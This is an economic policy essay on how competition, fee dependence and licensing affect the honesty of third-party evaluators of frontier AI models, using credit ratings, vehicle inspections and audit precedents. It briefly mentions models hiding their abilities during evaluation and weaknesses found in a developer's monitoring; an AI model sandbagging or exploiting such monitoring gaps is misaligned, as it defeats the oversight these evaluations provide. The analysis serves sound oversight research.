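Bribes needn't involve cash, and a certifier may gain simply by skipping work. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, apparently to save money. His best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly in return for lucrative additional business, and collapsed after the scandal. American law then separated auditing from consulting, but Strausz warns that this could make auditors less honest, because it reduces the future income they would lose if they were caught. Both effects could apply to Accenture, whose separate business with Anthropic gives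 it more to lose from a scandal but also a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

Some of his assumptions fit AI evaluation badly. In his model, buyers always discover a false certificate, but a dangerous AI model might cause no visible harm for years. Even if harm did appear, the public might not be able to tell whether the evaluator had been dishonest or mistaken. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, raise the same problem for certifiers in general. In the example above, even the sole certifier would take the bribe if the chance of exposure were below 75 per cent.

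The producers in Strausz's model also leave after one sale, so they can't punish a certifier for an honest report. Frontier developers return with new models and can refuse to work again with an evaluator that embarrassed them. An evaluator may therefore lose future work by being honest, the reverse of what happens in Strausz's model.

Finally, the threat of lost trust keeps a certifier honest only if people can stop using it. Andersen's clients could hire other accountants. If a law required evaluations and only one organisation could do them, the regulator might have to keep using it after a scandal, and the evaluator would know that in advance.

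Even an evaluator that cares about its reputation may not want to be known for accuracy. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that never rejects a good product but catches only some of the bad ones. Good sellers want it to be accurate, since buyers then trust the certificate. Bad sellers want that trust too, but they also need a chance of being certified. The certifier's profit is highest at an intermediate level of accuracy, and a certifier that seems too strict may deliberately become less careful. Bouvard and Levy quote a former executive of Moody's, the credit rating agency, who said the agency replaced a culture of getting ratings right with a "business-friendly" one.

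In their model, a second certifier reduces this problem if each seller can use only one. Good sellers choose the more accurate certifier, which pushes both to be careful. If sellers can use both, the problem gets worse, because each certifier compensates for the other's accuracy by being less accurate itself. This is a warning for AI, where developers already use several evaluators at once. But the effect depends on bad sellers being free to forgo certification. A law requiring every frontier developer to be evaluated would remove that choice, and a sole evaluator could then be strict without losing clients.

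### What a monopoly would disclose

Strausz's honest certifier publishes everything it finds. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, lets the certifier decide how much to reveal and reaches a much less favourable view of monopoly. In a class of markets, a sole certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

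An invented example shows why. Three sellers have products worth $0, $50 and $100, buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless, and the certifier charges everyone the same fee. If the certifier publishes exact values, it can charge $50 to two sellers or $100 to one, and earns $100 either way. If it calls all three products "certified", buyers learn almost nothing about each one and will pay the average value of $50 for any of them. All three sellers will then pay up to $50 for certification, and the certifier earns $150.

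A rival could offer to certify the best product at its exact value for $20. Its owner would keep $80 instead of nothing, so would leave. Each departure reveals more about the products that are left. The two remaining products would now be known to be worth only $25 on average, so the owner of the $50 product would also have a reason to leave.

The monopolist in this example is vague partly because its fee is fixed. If it could charge according to the result, it could publish exact values, charge one seller $50 and another $100, and again earn $150. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove more generally that flat fees lead a profit-maximising certifier to disclose less, though without making trade less efficient. Efficient trade would be little reassurance in AI evaluation, where the public wants to know about dangers whether or not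 anyone buys the model. Regulators favoured flat fees for credit ratings after the financial crisis, however, because fees that rise with the rating encourage inflated ratings.

Lizzeri and Strausz disagree about monopoly because they worry about different failures. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier chooses what to disclose and keeps its word, so the danger is that its certificates will be vague. Strausz assumes a certifier that is supposed to disclose everything but can take a bribe to issue a false certificate.

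Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, model a certifier that chooses its disclosure rule and can take bribes. Vague certificates make bribery less profitable because they narrow the difference in value between a good certificate and a bad one. A certifier that values the future highly can disclose everything and stay honest, but one that values it somewhat less can stay honest only by being less precise. So even if a monopoly evaluator resisted bribes, it might do so partly by publishing less precise results.

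On disclosure, AI evaluation is closer to Lizzeri's model. An evaluator can publish detailed results or only its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and nothing obliges it to publish the details. But Lizzeri's certifier tries to maximise profit, which describes Irregular or Faculty better than a nonprofit such as METR. Developers also negotiate what evaluators may publish, so new evaluators might compete by offering discretion. If developers shopped around for discreet evaluators, that could cancel out much of the extra disclosure that Lizzeri expects from competition.

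Strausz is right that an evaluator needs something valuable to lose, but his case for a single evaluator depends on false assurances being discovered. Lizzeri's case against monopoly doesn't depend on discovery, which makes it somewhat more persuasive for frontier AI. Neither model includes evaluators funded by donations or developers that control access, so neither establishes how many evaluators there should be.

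### Sharing tests without sharing judgement

Much of the cost advantage of having few evaluators comes from not duplicating resources such as test sets and secure computing. Several evaluators could share these resources and still reach their own conclusions. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. Test sets and secure computing belong mainly to the first two steps. The third includes deciding which dangers matter, whether the evidence supports a developer's claims and what the public should know.

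Suppose $7 million of each evaluator's $10 million fixed cost pays for tests and computing that all of them could share, and the other $3 million pays for its own staff. If n evaluators share those tests and computing and do 40 assessments a year between them, the average cost per assessment in millions of dollars is (7 + 3n)/40 + 0.5. Eight evaluators would cost about $1.28 million per assessment instead of $2.5 million. A budget of $1.0 million per assessment would support four evaluators instead of two.

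Esposito and Zhang propose a similar arrangement for test questions, with protected pools, public procedures, independent governance and continuing public or semi-public funding. They argue that private producers invest too little in good tests because most of the benefit goes to others. They also distinguish publishing the questions, which lets developers train models on them, from publishing the procedures, which helps outsiders judge whether the tests are sound. For software, Stein and colleagues recommend common standards such as Inspect, the British institute's open-source framework for running evaluations.

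Every evaluator using a shared pool of tests would see the questions, and developers might see them too when they ran their models on the tests, so the secrecy problem would return. A faulty question could also mislead every evaluator at once. Whoever wrote the tests would decide which dangers everyone looked for, which is itself a judgement. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test's developers built it. Evaluators using the pool would therefore need its design records and the freedom to add their own tests.

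Reviewing risk reports is easier to divide among several organisations because it requires few facilities. Four reviewers could read the same report and test results and reach separate conclusions. This would mainly require extra time from the reviewers and from the developer's staff who answer their questions.

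## When rivalry between evaluators lowers their standards

Four reviewers of the same risk report tell the public more than one would, as long as the public sees all four conclusions. If the developer can publish the most favorable review and withhold the other three, it is better off with four reviewers than with one, and each reviewer has a reason to write the most favorable review.

Evaluator shopping means choosing an evaluator because it is likely to give a favourable result, or publishing only the most favourable of several results. Accountants call this audit shopping or opinion shopping.

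Evaluators can also disagree honestly, for instance because one team allowed a model more attempts at each task. A developer isn't shopping for a favorable result if it publishes both findings, or if it picks SecureBio over a hacking specialist to test biological knowledge. It is shopping if it would have chosen differently when expecting the opposite result. Outsiders can't observe what a developer expected, but they can sometimes check the order of events. A developer that names its evaluators before testing starts, and then publishes everything they find, has much less opportunity to shop than one that names them afterwards.

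### How to find a pass

Suppose each evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of passing a faulty model, evaluators' mistakes are independent, and the developer publishes only passes. A developer that can try n evaluators then has a 1 − 0.7ⁿ chance of getting at least one pass for a faulty model. The last column of the table also assumes that one model in five is faulty and that each evaluator passes 90 per cent of sound models.

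| Evaluators the developer can try | Chance that a faulty model gets a pass | Share of models with a published pass that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |

With five evaluators, 17 per cent of models with a published pass are faulty, compared with 20 per cent of all models. The pass is now almost worthless, though no evaluator has been dishonest or lowered its standards.

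If the developer had to publish all five results, readers could reject any model that failed two or more of the tests. Only 3 per cent of faulty models would then get past the same evaluators, compared with 30 per cent for a single evaluator. Readers would also mistakenly reject 8 per cent of sound models instead of 10.

Real evaluators share methods, so their mistakes overlap, and a developer gains less from shopping around for a favorable result. If every evaluator missed the same faults, a developer would gain nothing from a second opinion. But a developer may also know in advance which evaluator is lenient and go there first. It would then have no bad result to hide, so requiring it to publish every result wouldn't reveal that it had shopped around.

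### Two models of ratings shopping

Most of the theory comes from research on credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models agencies whose estimates are right on average and an issuer who can collect several ratings and disclose only the best one. Buying another rating is hardly worthwhile for a simple asset, because the agencies nearly agree, but it becomes worthwhile for a complex asset, such as a bundle of thousands of mortgages, because their estimates differ more.

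Choosing the highest rating inflates it more when there are more agencies to choose from and when the asset is more complex. Suppose each agency is independently equally likely to rate an asset x points too high or x points too low. A single rating is then correct on average, but the higher of two is too high by x/2 on average, and the highest of three by 3x/4. If x is 2 points for a simple bond and 20 for a complex one, choosing between two agencies inflates the rating by an average of 1 point for the simple bond and 10 for the complex one. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition between agencies would make this bias worse.

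If the same holds for AI, developers should gain the most from shopping for an evaluator when the evaluations are hardest. Competent evaluators will mostly agree on how many questions a model answered correctly, but they may disagree widely about whether it is hiding its abilities.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) also allows the agencies to be dishonest. Its model has three sources of trouble: agencies can understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency that offers a bad rating may lose the sale. Like the certifier in Strausz's model, it weighs what it can earn now by understating risk against the future business it would lose if caught.

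In this model, two agencies serve investors worse than one and reduce total welfare, but only if the issuer can see a rating before deciding whether to buy it and some investors are trusting enough to ignore the possibility that the issuer rejected another rating. The comparison also assumes that agencies follow the same rating policy whether there are one or two of them. The duopoly therefore does worse because the issuer has a second chance to get a good rating, even if the agencies are no less honest than a monopolist would be. If competition made the agencies more honest, the duopoly might do better than the monopoly. Bolton and colleagues propose removing the first condition by requiring issuers to pay before seeing a rating and making every rating an agency produces public.

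Some buyers of AI products resemble the trusting investors. A government institute might discount a pass from an evaluator it knows to be lenient, but a hospital buying an AI product might see only that the underlying model had passed, so a developer could win the hospital's trust by shopping for a lenient evaluator.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated credit rating, and legislators and regulators repeatedly called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's market share, which varied between industries and over time, to measure the competition the two incumbents faced.

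As competition increased, the incumbents' ratings rose, but they became less closely correlated with the yields that investors demanded on the bonds and predicted less accurately which borrowers would default. Safer companies could explain the higher ratings, but they wouldn't explain why the ratings became less informative. A lenient newcomer can't be the whole explanation either, because the decline appeared in the incumbents' own ratings.

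The finding is disputed, however, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition but controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings.

The evidence from ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings from four agencies between 2000 and 2016. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after the smaller agency DBRS did. DBRS itself, however, seems to have rated leniently to win business. Stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less prone to inflate ratings. The theory of ratings shopping is therefore better supported than the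 claim that a third agency lowered standards.

### Car inspections

Vehicle emissions tests give much clearer evidence than credit ratings because there are millions of them, each with a simple result. The driver wants the car to pass and bears little of the harm if it pollutes. A developer is in a similar position if its model mostly endangers other people.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities can't undercut one another. Many also repair cars, and a loyal customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same facility the next year.

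Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93 per cent, so this is equivalent to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the fifth or sixth rival.

The researchers controlled for make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, but cars in areas with many testing facilities may still have been in better condition. Two other comparisons also point to leniency. Some facilities test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, so they can't lose customers to competitors, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of rivals nearby. Among cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to cheat by wiping the fault codes from the onboard computer, each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25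 points, while the effect for newer cars was close to zero.

New facilities were stricter than established ones when they had no rivals nearby, but their pass rates rose much faster as the number of rivals increased. Two-fifths of them closed within a year, so they could hardly risk turning customers away. This is a concern for AI evaluation because many evaluators are new and the usual way to reduce concentration is to attract more.

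The effect in New York is small, and nobody retested the cars. Barahona, Montero and Skorin think American studies find small effects because those markets were already crowded (*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, 2026). They studied Chile, where about half of local markets outside the capital had a single firm. Between 2015 and 2024 the government let additional firms into 13 of these markets. The researchers used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare the same vehicles at the same stations before and after a rival arrived.

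Pass rates at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions part of the inspection, they rose from about 90 to about 95 per cent, so the stations rejected half as many cars on emissions as before. The effect was strongest where the existing station had been a monopoly. It began about six months before the rival opened, possibly because the station wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time its customers had a choice. Inspections also became 26 per cent shorter, but the stations were no cleaner or better run.

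Chilean inspection stations aren't allowed to repair cars, so they weren't protecting a repair business as New York's garages may have been. The researchers explain the change with a model in which stations can get stuck being lenient. Suppose 100 drivers each pay $1 for an inspection, and a lenient station expects penalties of 27 cents per driver. If only one of two stations is lenient, it attracts two-thirds of the drivers, and the rest go to the strict station because its queue is shorter. These figures, chosen to fit the model, give each station the following profit.

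| | Rival is strict | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Station is strict | $50 | $33 |
| Station is lenient | $49 | $36.50 |

Both stations do best if both are strict. But if one expects its rival to be lenient, it earns more by being lenient too. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be strict or lenient, it earns about $42 on average by being strict and about $43 by being lenient. A station with no rival earns more by being strict, $100 compared with $73.

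Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend a single operator for each local market, with firms competing for the contract instead of for drivers. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already use monopolies.

There are some reasons for caution. Only 13 markets gained a competitor, and the estimates are smaller and noisier if the analysis doesn't include a separate trend for each station. The researchers also report that air pollution rose by about 20 per cent where a competitor entered, which seems like a large increase given that the change affected about one older car in twenty. Still, the change from one station to two is the best evidence available that rivalry itself can lower an inspector's standards.

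The vehicle inspection case is harder to apply to AI. A sole inspection station can be strict because drivers must have their cars inspected and can't go elsewhere. A frontier developer can usually decline an evaluation altogether, so until a law requires testing, even a monopoly evaluator can lose clients by being strict.

The Chilean case also shows that leniency doesn't depend on hiding results. Most stations sent their results to the ministry automatically, and all did by 2024, yet pass rates rose. Publishing every result stops a developer from discarding honest failures, but evaluators could still fail fewer models to attract developers.

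### Company audits

Financial audits resemble frontier AI evaluation more closely because they rely on confidential records and require a lot of judgement, but the evidence on them is much less clear.

In *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (2013), Newton, Wang and Wilkins compared American metropolitan areas and found that restatements, which are companies' corrections to accounts their auditors had already approved, were more likely where auditors faced more competition. Boone, Khurana and Raman had also compared metropolitan areas in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* (2012), but found the reverse. Auditors in more concentrated markets were more tolerant of the accounting adjustments that companies use to reach their profit targets.

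The two studies measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. A restatement happens only if someone discovers the error. If auditors in a concentrated market are complacent, errors might go undiscovered, and audits would appear better than they are. Measures based on accounting adjustments avoid that problem, but researchers have to estimate which adjustments were unjustified.

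Francis, Michas and Seavey, in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (2013), distinguished two kinds of concentration across 42 countries: the combined market share of the four largest audit firms, and how unequally those four divide it. A large combined share didn't appear to harm the quality of their clients' accounts, and was associated with better quality by some measures. Quality was lower where one or two of the four dominated the others, which the combined share alone doesn't measure.

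Neither result supports a general rule that more auditors, or fewer, produce better audits. Auditing also has protections that AI evaluation lacks. Listed companies must have an audit and publish the auditor's opinion, and in the United States they must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements behind it. Even with these protections, a later study by Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) found that American companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, particularly where auditors faced more competition.

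### Would licensing prevent it?

The same dispute has begun over AI auditors. Fathom, a governance nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, wants governments to set outcome-based safety standards and license independent organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would need certification from a licensed organisation and would get some protection from legal liability. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

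The policy analyst Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that developers want quick, cheap oversight, so an evaluator that did more than the government's minimum would lose business in such a market. His main precedent is the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid agencies to rate bundles of loans, and an agency that refused the top grade could expect the bank to try a more compliant competitor. The government recognised those agencies, but Scholl thinks this recognition did little to restrain them because the penalties came years after the fees and never threatened the firms' survival.

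In some markets, customers push evaluators to keep their standards high. Someone buying a building, for example, wants the fire inspector to be strict. Scholl doubts that AI buyers will always want strict evaluators, because much of the possible harm would fall on other people. Some buyers might even take minimal compliance as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features.

Freedman agrees that evaluators can become beholden to developers for revenue. He told CNBC that without government oversight, they might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. He sees the licence as the solution. An evaluator that gave one developer a false pass would risk its business with all of them.

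In the Chilean model, licensing can work by raising the expected penalty for leniency. In the example above, if that penalty rose from 27 cents per driver to 34, a station would earn more by being strict whatever its rival did. This depends on whether a regulator can make the penalty large enough and likely enough.

Inspection agencies have found this difficult. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its testing facilities, some undercover, and revoked 66 licences. In Chile, enforcement agents visit stations unannounced about once a week, and over ten years the government ended three concessions because firms had issued certificates without inspecting the vehicles. Leniency persisted in both places. When all stations are similarly lenient, regulators can't identify any of them by an unusually high pass rate.

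An AI regulator would have an advantage over regulators of car inspection, because it would have far fewer evaluations to supervise and could repeat some of them itself. But Fathom's standards concern outcomes, so a false pass may not come to light for years. A regulator with only a few licensed organisations might also hesitate to close one. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would be left.

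Scholl's case is the stronger one as long as developers choose their own verifier. Random assignment would stop evaluators competing to please developers, but Scholl dismisses it because he thinks it would also destroy their incentive to improve. This objection is less convincing. Chile's stations compete for concessions before they serve any drivers, and evaluators could similarly compete on quality for a licence, even if someone else then assigned their clients.

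### Whether developers shop now

Rivalry between evaluators is most dangerous when the developer both chooses the evaluator and can hide the result. If the developer hides unfavourable results, even an honest evaluator's published findings look more favourable than its findings as a whole, and evaluators who want to be chosen have a reason to become less honest. Frontier developers can usually do both today, unless a contract guarantees the evaluator's right to publish.

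That doesn't prove that developers shop for lenient evaluators. A developer can only shop if at least two evaluators could do the same job, and in most specialisms it would struggle to find them. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, for instance, have largely separate assignments. Developers have also let outsiders publish embarrassing findings, such as the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. For now, a developer that wants an easier evaluation can offer less time, narrow the questions or skip the test, all of which are simpler than finding a lenient rival.

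A developer could also limit what evaluators hear. Two of the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. If the employees were right, this would be a different problem from shopping among evaluators, but the effect would be similar, because even a strict evaluator can give a favourable verdict if nobody tells it what is wrong.

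Shopping for favourable evaluations will become easier as the market grows. Freedman expects an "influx of capital" into evaluation, and new firms will need clients quickly, as New York's new garages did. The most direct way to detect this shopping would be to have developers list every evaluation in a register when they commission it. If the results that never appeared were the unfavourable ones, readers could infer that developers had withheld them for that reason.

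The car studies suggest other checks. Researchers could test whether evaluators that report serious problems are less likely to get the developer's next model, just as New York's drivers were less likely to return to a garage that had failed them. They could compare an evaluator's findings before and after a competitor enters its specialism. A public body could repeat a sample of private evaluations and compare the results, as can be done with car inspections in California, where state officials rejected cars more than twice as often as private inspectors did. Researchers could also look for a cluster of models judged just short of a developer's own danger threshold, similar to the suspiciously large number of emissions readings found just below the legal limit in Chile.

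These comparisons worked for cars because there were millions of inspections. A handful of developers release a few major models a year, which is too few cases for statistics to show much. Investigators would learn more from contracts, draft reports and developers' stated reasons for not rehiring an evaluator, but nearly all of these are confidential.

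## Dependence on a few clients for fees

A developer that supplies much of an evaluator's income can influence it without asking for anything. Suppose an evaluator has 40 staff and gets 60 per cent of its income from one client. That client in effect pays 24 salaries, and the director knows this when she decides whether to spend another week on a worrying result and whether to call it "serious" or "notable" in the summary. An investigator might find no message asking for a softer report. The evaluator could survive losing a client that provided 5 per cent of its income, which would cover only two salaries.

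Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor about to publish an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### One client against all the others

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) compares the profit an auditor expects from keeping one client with the profit it would lose from all its other clients if someone caught it being lenient. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains where the profit from a single client comes from. An auditor's first year with a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Later years cost less, and the auditor can charge more than they cost because any replacement would have to learn everything again. Auditors anticipate this profit when they bid for a new client, so they offer the first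 audit below cost.

Suppose a client's first audit costs the auditor $1.5 million, and each later one costs $1 million and brings in $1.2 million. If the auditor expects to keep the client for four more years, it can bid as little as $0.7 million for the first audit and still break even, ignoring interest. It then loses $0.8 million on that audit and recovers the money only if the client stays, so it depends on the client from the first year.

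A simplified version of DeAngelo's argument shows how the other clients can keep the auditor honest. Let R be the future profit from the client under audit, O the future profit from all the others, and p the chance that someone discovers a lenient report. Assume that an honest report would lose the client, which leaves the auditor with O. A lenient report keeps all the clients unless someone discovers it, in which case they all leave. Honesty is at least as profitable if

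O ≥ (1 − p)(R + O), which is the same as R/(R + O) ≤ p

The left side of the second inequality is the client's share of the auditor's profits. Honesty therefore pays only if that share is no larger than the chance of discovery. A client that supplies 5 per cent of profits can't corrupt an auditor that has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, but a client that supplies 70 per cent can. If an honest report would lose the client only half the time, the chance of discovery needs to be only half as large. DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones because each client supplies a smaller share of a large firm's profits.

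Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic and objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditors' costs fall much as they gain experience with a client. Such a fall is more plausible in embedded evaluation, where a team has to learn a developer's internal systems before it can find many problems in them.

The assumption that the other clients would leave is harder to defend for AI. A listed company has reason to drop a disgraced auditor because investors may stop trusting its accounts. A developer might be content to keep an evaluator that had been lenient with a competitor, and would leave only if its customers or a government stopped accepting the evaluator's reports. If they kept accepting them, even an evaluator with dozens of clients could lose one by being strict but would lose none by being lenient.

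### When the other income has to come from other work

Credit rating agencies often say that they wouldn't inflate ratings because their reputation is too valuable. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests that claim in a formal model and finds that it holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings with certainty. It is plausible that a good reputation would have this effect if investors believe a trusted agency's top grade, since the grade is then worth more to the seller.

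An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why the source of income matters. An agency earns $100 million a year and can raise its income from complex products by half if it inflates their ratings. Each year it does so, there is a 10 per cent chance of a scandal that would destroy its $300 million business, an expected loss of $30 million. Inflating the ratings isn't worth the risk if complex products bring in $40 million, because the agency gains only $20 million, but it is worth it if they bring in $80 million, because the gain is then $40 million.

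Mathis and colleagues report that, other things equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA, the top grade, rose over the eight years before they wrote. This fits their prediction, but sellers shopping for the best rating could have produced the same pattern.

Not all economists agree that reputation fails. Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that it keeps ratings sound even when the seller pays, and they are more concerned about regulators' reliance on ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro take a middle position in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, arguing that the value of a reputation changes with fees, the likelihood of defaults and the competition for analysts. An agency might then be less careful in a boom, when business is plentiful and few borrowers default, than in a slump. If evaluators behave similarly, their record from a quiet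 year is a poor guide to how they will behave when developers are spending heavily and hiring away the evaluators' best staff.

Adding clients satisfies DeAngelo's condition but may not satisfy the one in *Rating the raters*. An evaluator with ten developers paying equal fees depends little on any one of them, but all its income still comes from judging frontier models, where outsiders struggle to check its conclusions. To meet the second condition, it would need to sell some other kind of work to customers who would leave if they stopped trusting it.

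### The 15 per cent rules

Accounting regulators use a percentage threshold to limit an audit firm's dependence on a single client. The two best-known rules are in the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants and in EU Regulation 537/2014. Both compare the total fees a client pays, for auditing and anything else, with the audit firm's total fees. Their 15 per cent threshold applies to "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, and neither rule covers AI evaluators.

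| | International ethics code | EU Regulation 537/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| When it first applies | The client exceeds 15 per cent for two years in a row | The client exceeds 15 per cent for three years in a row |
| What happens then | The firm tells the client's board and decides whether an outside accountant should review the second year's audit before the opinion comes out | The firm tells the client's audit committee, which considers having another auditor review the work before the report comes out |
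| How long the firm can stay | It must resign after the fifth year in a row, unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay and a regulator or professional body agrees | The audit committee can let it stay for at most two more years |

For other clients, the international code sets the threshold at 30 per cent for five years in a row, and the remedy is an outside review. These percentages determine when someone else has to check the auditor's work, though an auditor's independence does not change abruptly at any of them.

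An evaluator whose only income was fees from six frontier developers would get more than 15 per cent of that income from at least one of them. If all six paid the same, each would supply 16.7 per cent, and if they paid different amounts, at least one would supply more. Seven clients paying equal fees would supply 14.3 per cent each, so seven is the minimum needed to keep every client at or below 15 per cent. Their fees could not differ much, because if no client supplies more than 15 per cent, the smallest must supply at least 10 per cent.

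Few evaluators could hope to work for all six signatories of the White House accord, and an evaluator with fewer developers as clients needs more of its fees from other customers. If no customer may provide more than 15 per cent of its fees and its frontier clients all pay the same amount, an evaluator with six frontier clients needs at least 10 per cent of its fees from elsewhere. That minimum rises to 55 per cent with three frontier clients and 85 per cent with one.

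The requirement to resign would work badly for evaluators. An evaluator with six equal clients would have to leave all six after the fifth year, even though each was only slightly over the limit. If it left just one, the remaining five would each supply 20 per cent of its fees. An auditor can usually replace a large client with several smaller ones, but an evaluator has only a few frontier developers to choose from.

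Outside review is easier to adopt. If an evaluator depends heavily on a few clients, a second evaluator could check its report before publication, looking especially for anything the draft omits or understates. This would still require a second competent organisation and a developer willing to show it the evidence.

### Does a large firm solve the problem?

A large firm with thousands of other customers, such as Accenture, would easily stay under 15 per cent. When Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture in September 2026, it said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year. Some of Anthropic's share may go to other evaluators or to shared tools, but even if Accenture received all of it, $200 million would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of roughly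 $70 billion in its 2025 financial year.

Accenture could therefore lose the contract without much damage, and almost all its income comes from other work. It appears to satisfy both DeAngelo's condition and that of Mathis and colleagues. But the arguments also depend on Accenture losing other income if someone caught it being lenient. A bank that pays Accenture to run its software probably wouldn't leave because Faculty had overlooked a flaw in Anthropic's Claude models.

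Some of Accenture's other income depends on Claude doing well. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies would form an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest ever deployment. The companies also planned a joint product for heads of corporate IT and a jointly funded centre for designing new products. The deal runs for three years on undisclosed financial terms, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*. Accenture also promotes Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic.

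Much of the money from this business would come from the companies that hire Accenture to install Claude. A rule that counted only Anthropic's payments would miss that money, even though a damaging report on Claude could reduce Accenture's sales. The ethics code for accountants treats such arrangements separately from fees. It bars an audit firm from marketing joint products with an audit client, or distributing the client's products, unless the financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant to both. A dedicated business group with 30,000 trained staff would probably not meet that exception.

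Accenture has some points in its favour. Anthropic says the firm's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models, which is believable. The agreement isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had also announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. If customers lost confidence in Claude, Accenture could sell them OpenAI's models instead. That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still lose from any finding that made businesses more cautious about AI in general.

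Other large firms have similar ties. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology, execute deals* (2026) describes an expanded alliance with PwC, one of the biggest accounting firms, and Anthropic's *Service partners* page lists Deloitte, which is another. The diversified firms with enough staff to evaluate AI are often the ones that developers want as sales partners. A regulator that wanted a large evaluator with no commercial ties to developers might have very few to choose from.

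In the long term, Anthropic wants the money for evaluation to come from government or a pooled fund, an idea it put forward in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It said it would pay Accenture itself for now because the work was important and urgent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the company announced the payment and its preference for a different system at the same time. This admission is good evidence that the conflict of interest is real, since Anthropic had a commercial reason to play it down. Whether the conflict will affect Faculty's findings is unknown. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic was still working on the arrangement.

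### Enron and the Houston office

An office of an audit firm can depend on a client that supplies little of the firm's total revenue. Enron, the energy company, paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. This was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which exceeded $8 billion. But Andersen's Houston office ran the audit, and accounting researchers have estimated that Enron supplied more than a third of that office's fees from listed companies. Andersen as a whole could have replaced the income fairly easily, but Enron was the Houston partners' most important client.

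In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal record of the meeting, they considered its aggressive accounting and thought its fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept Enron, which went bankrupt that December. This doesn't prove that the fees caused the audit to fail, but a test set at 15 per cent of the whole firm's fees would not have flagged Enron. Under the international ethics code, firms are now also supposed to consider dependence at the level of an office or partner, though the code sets no percentage for either.

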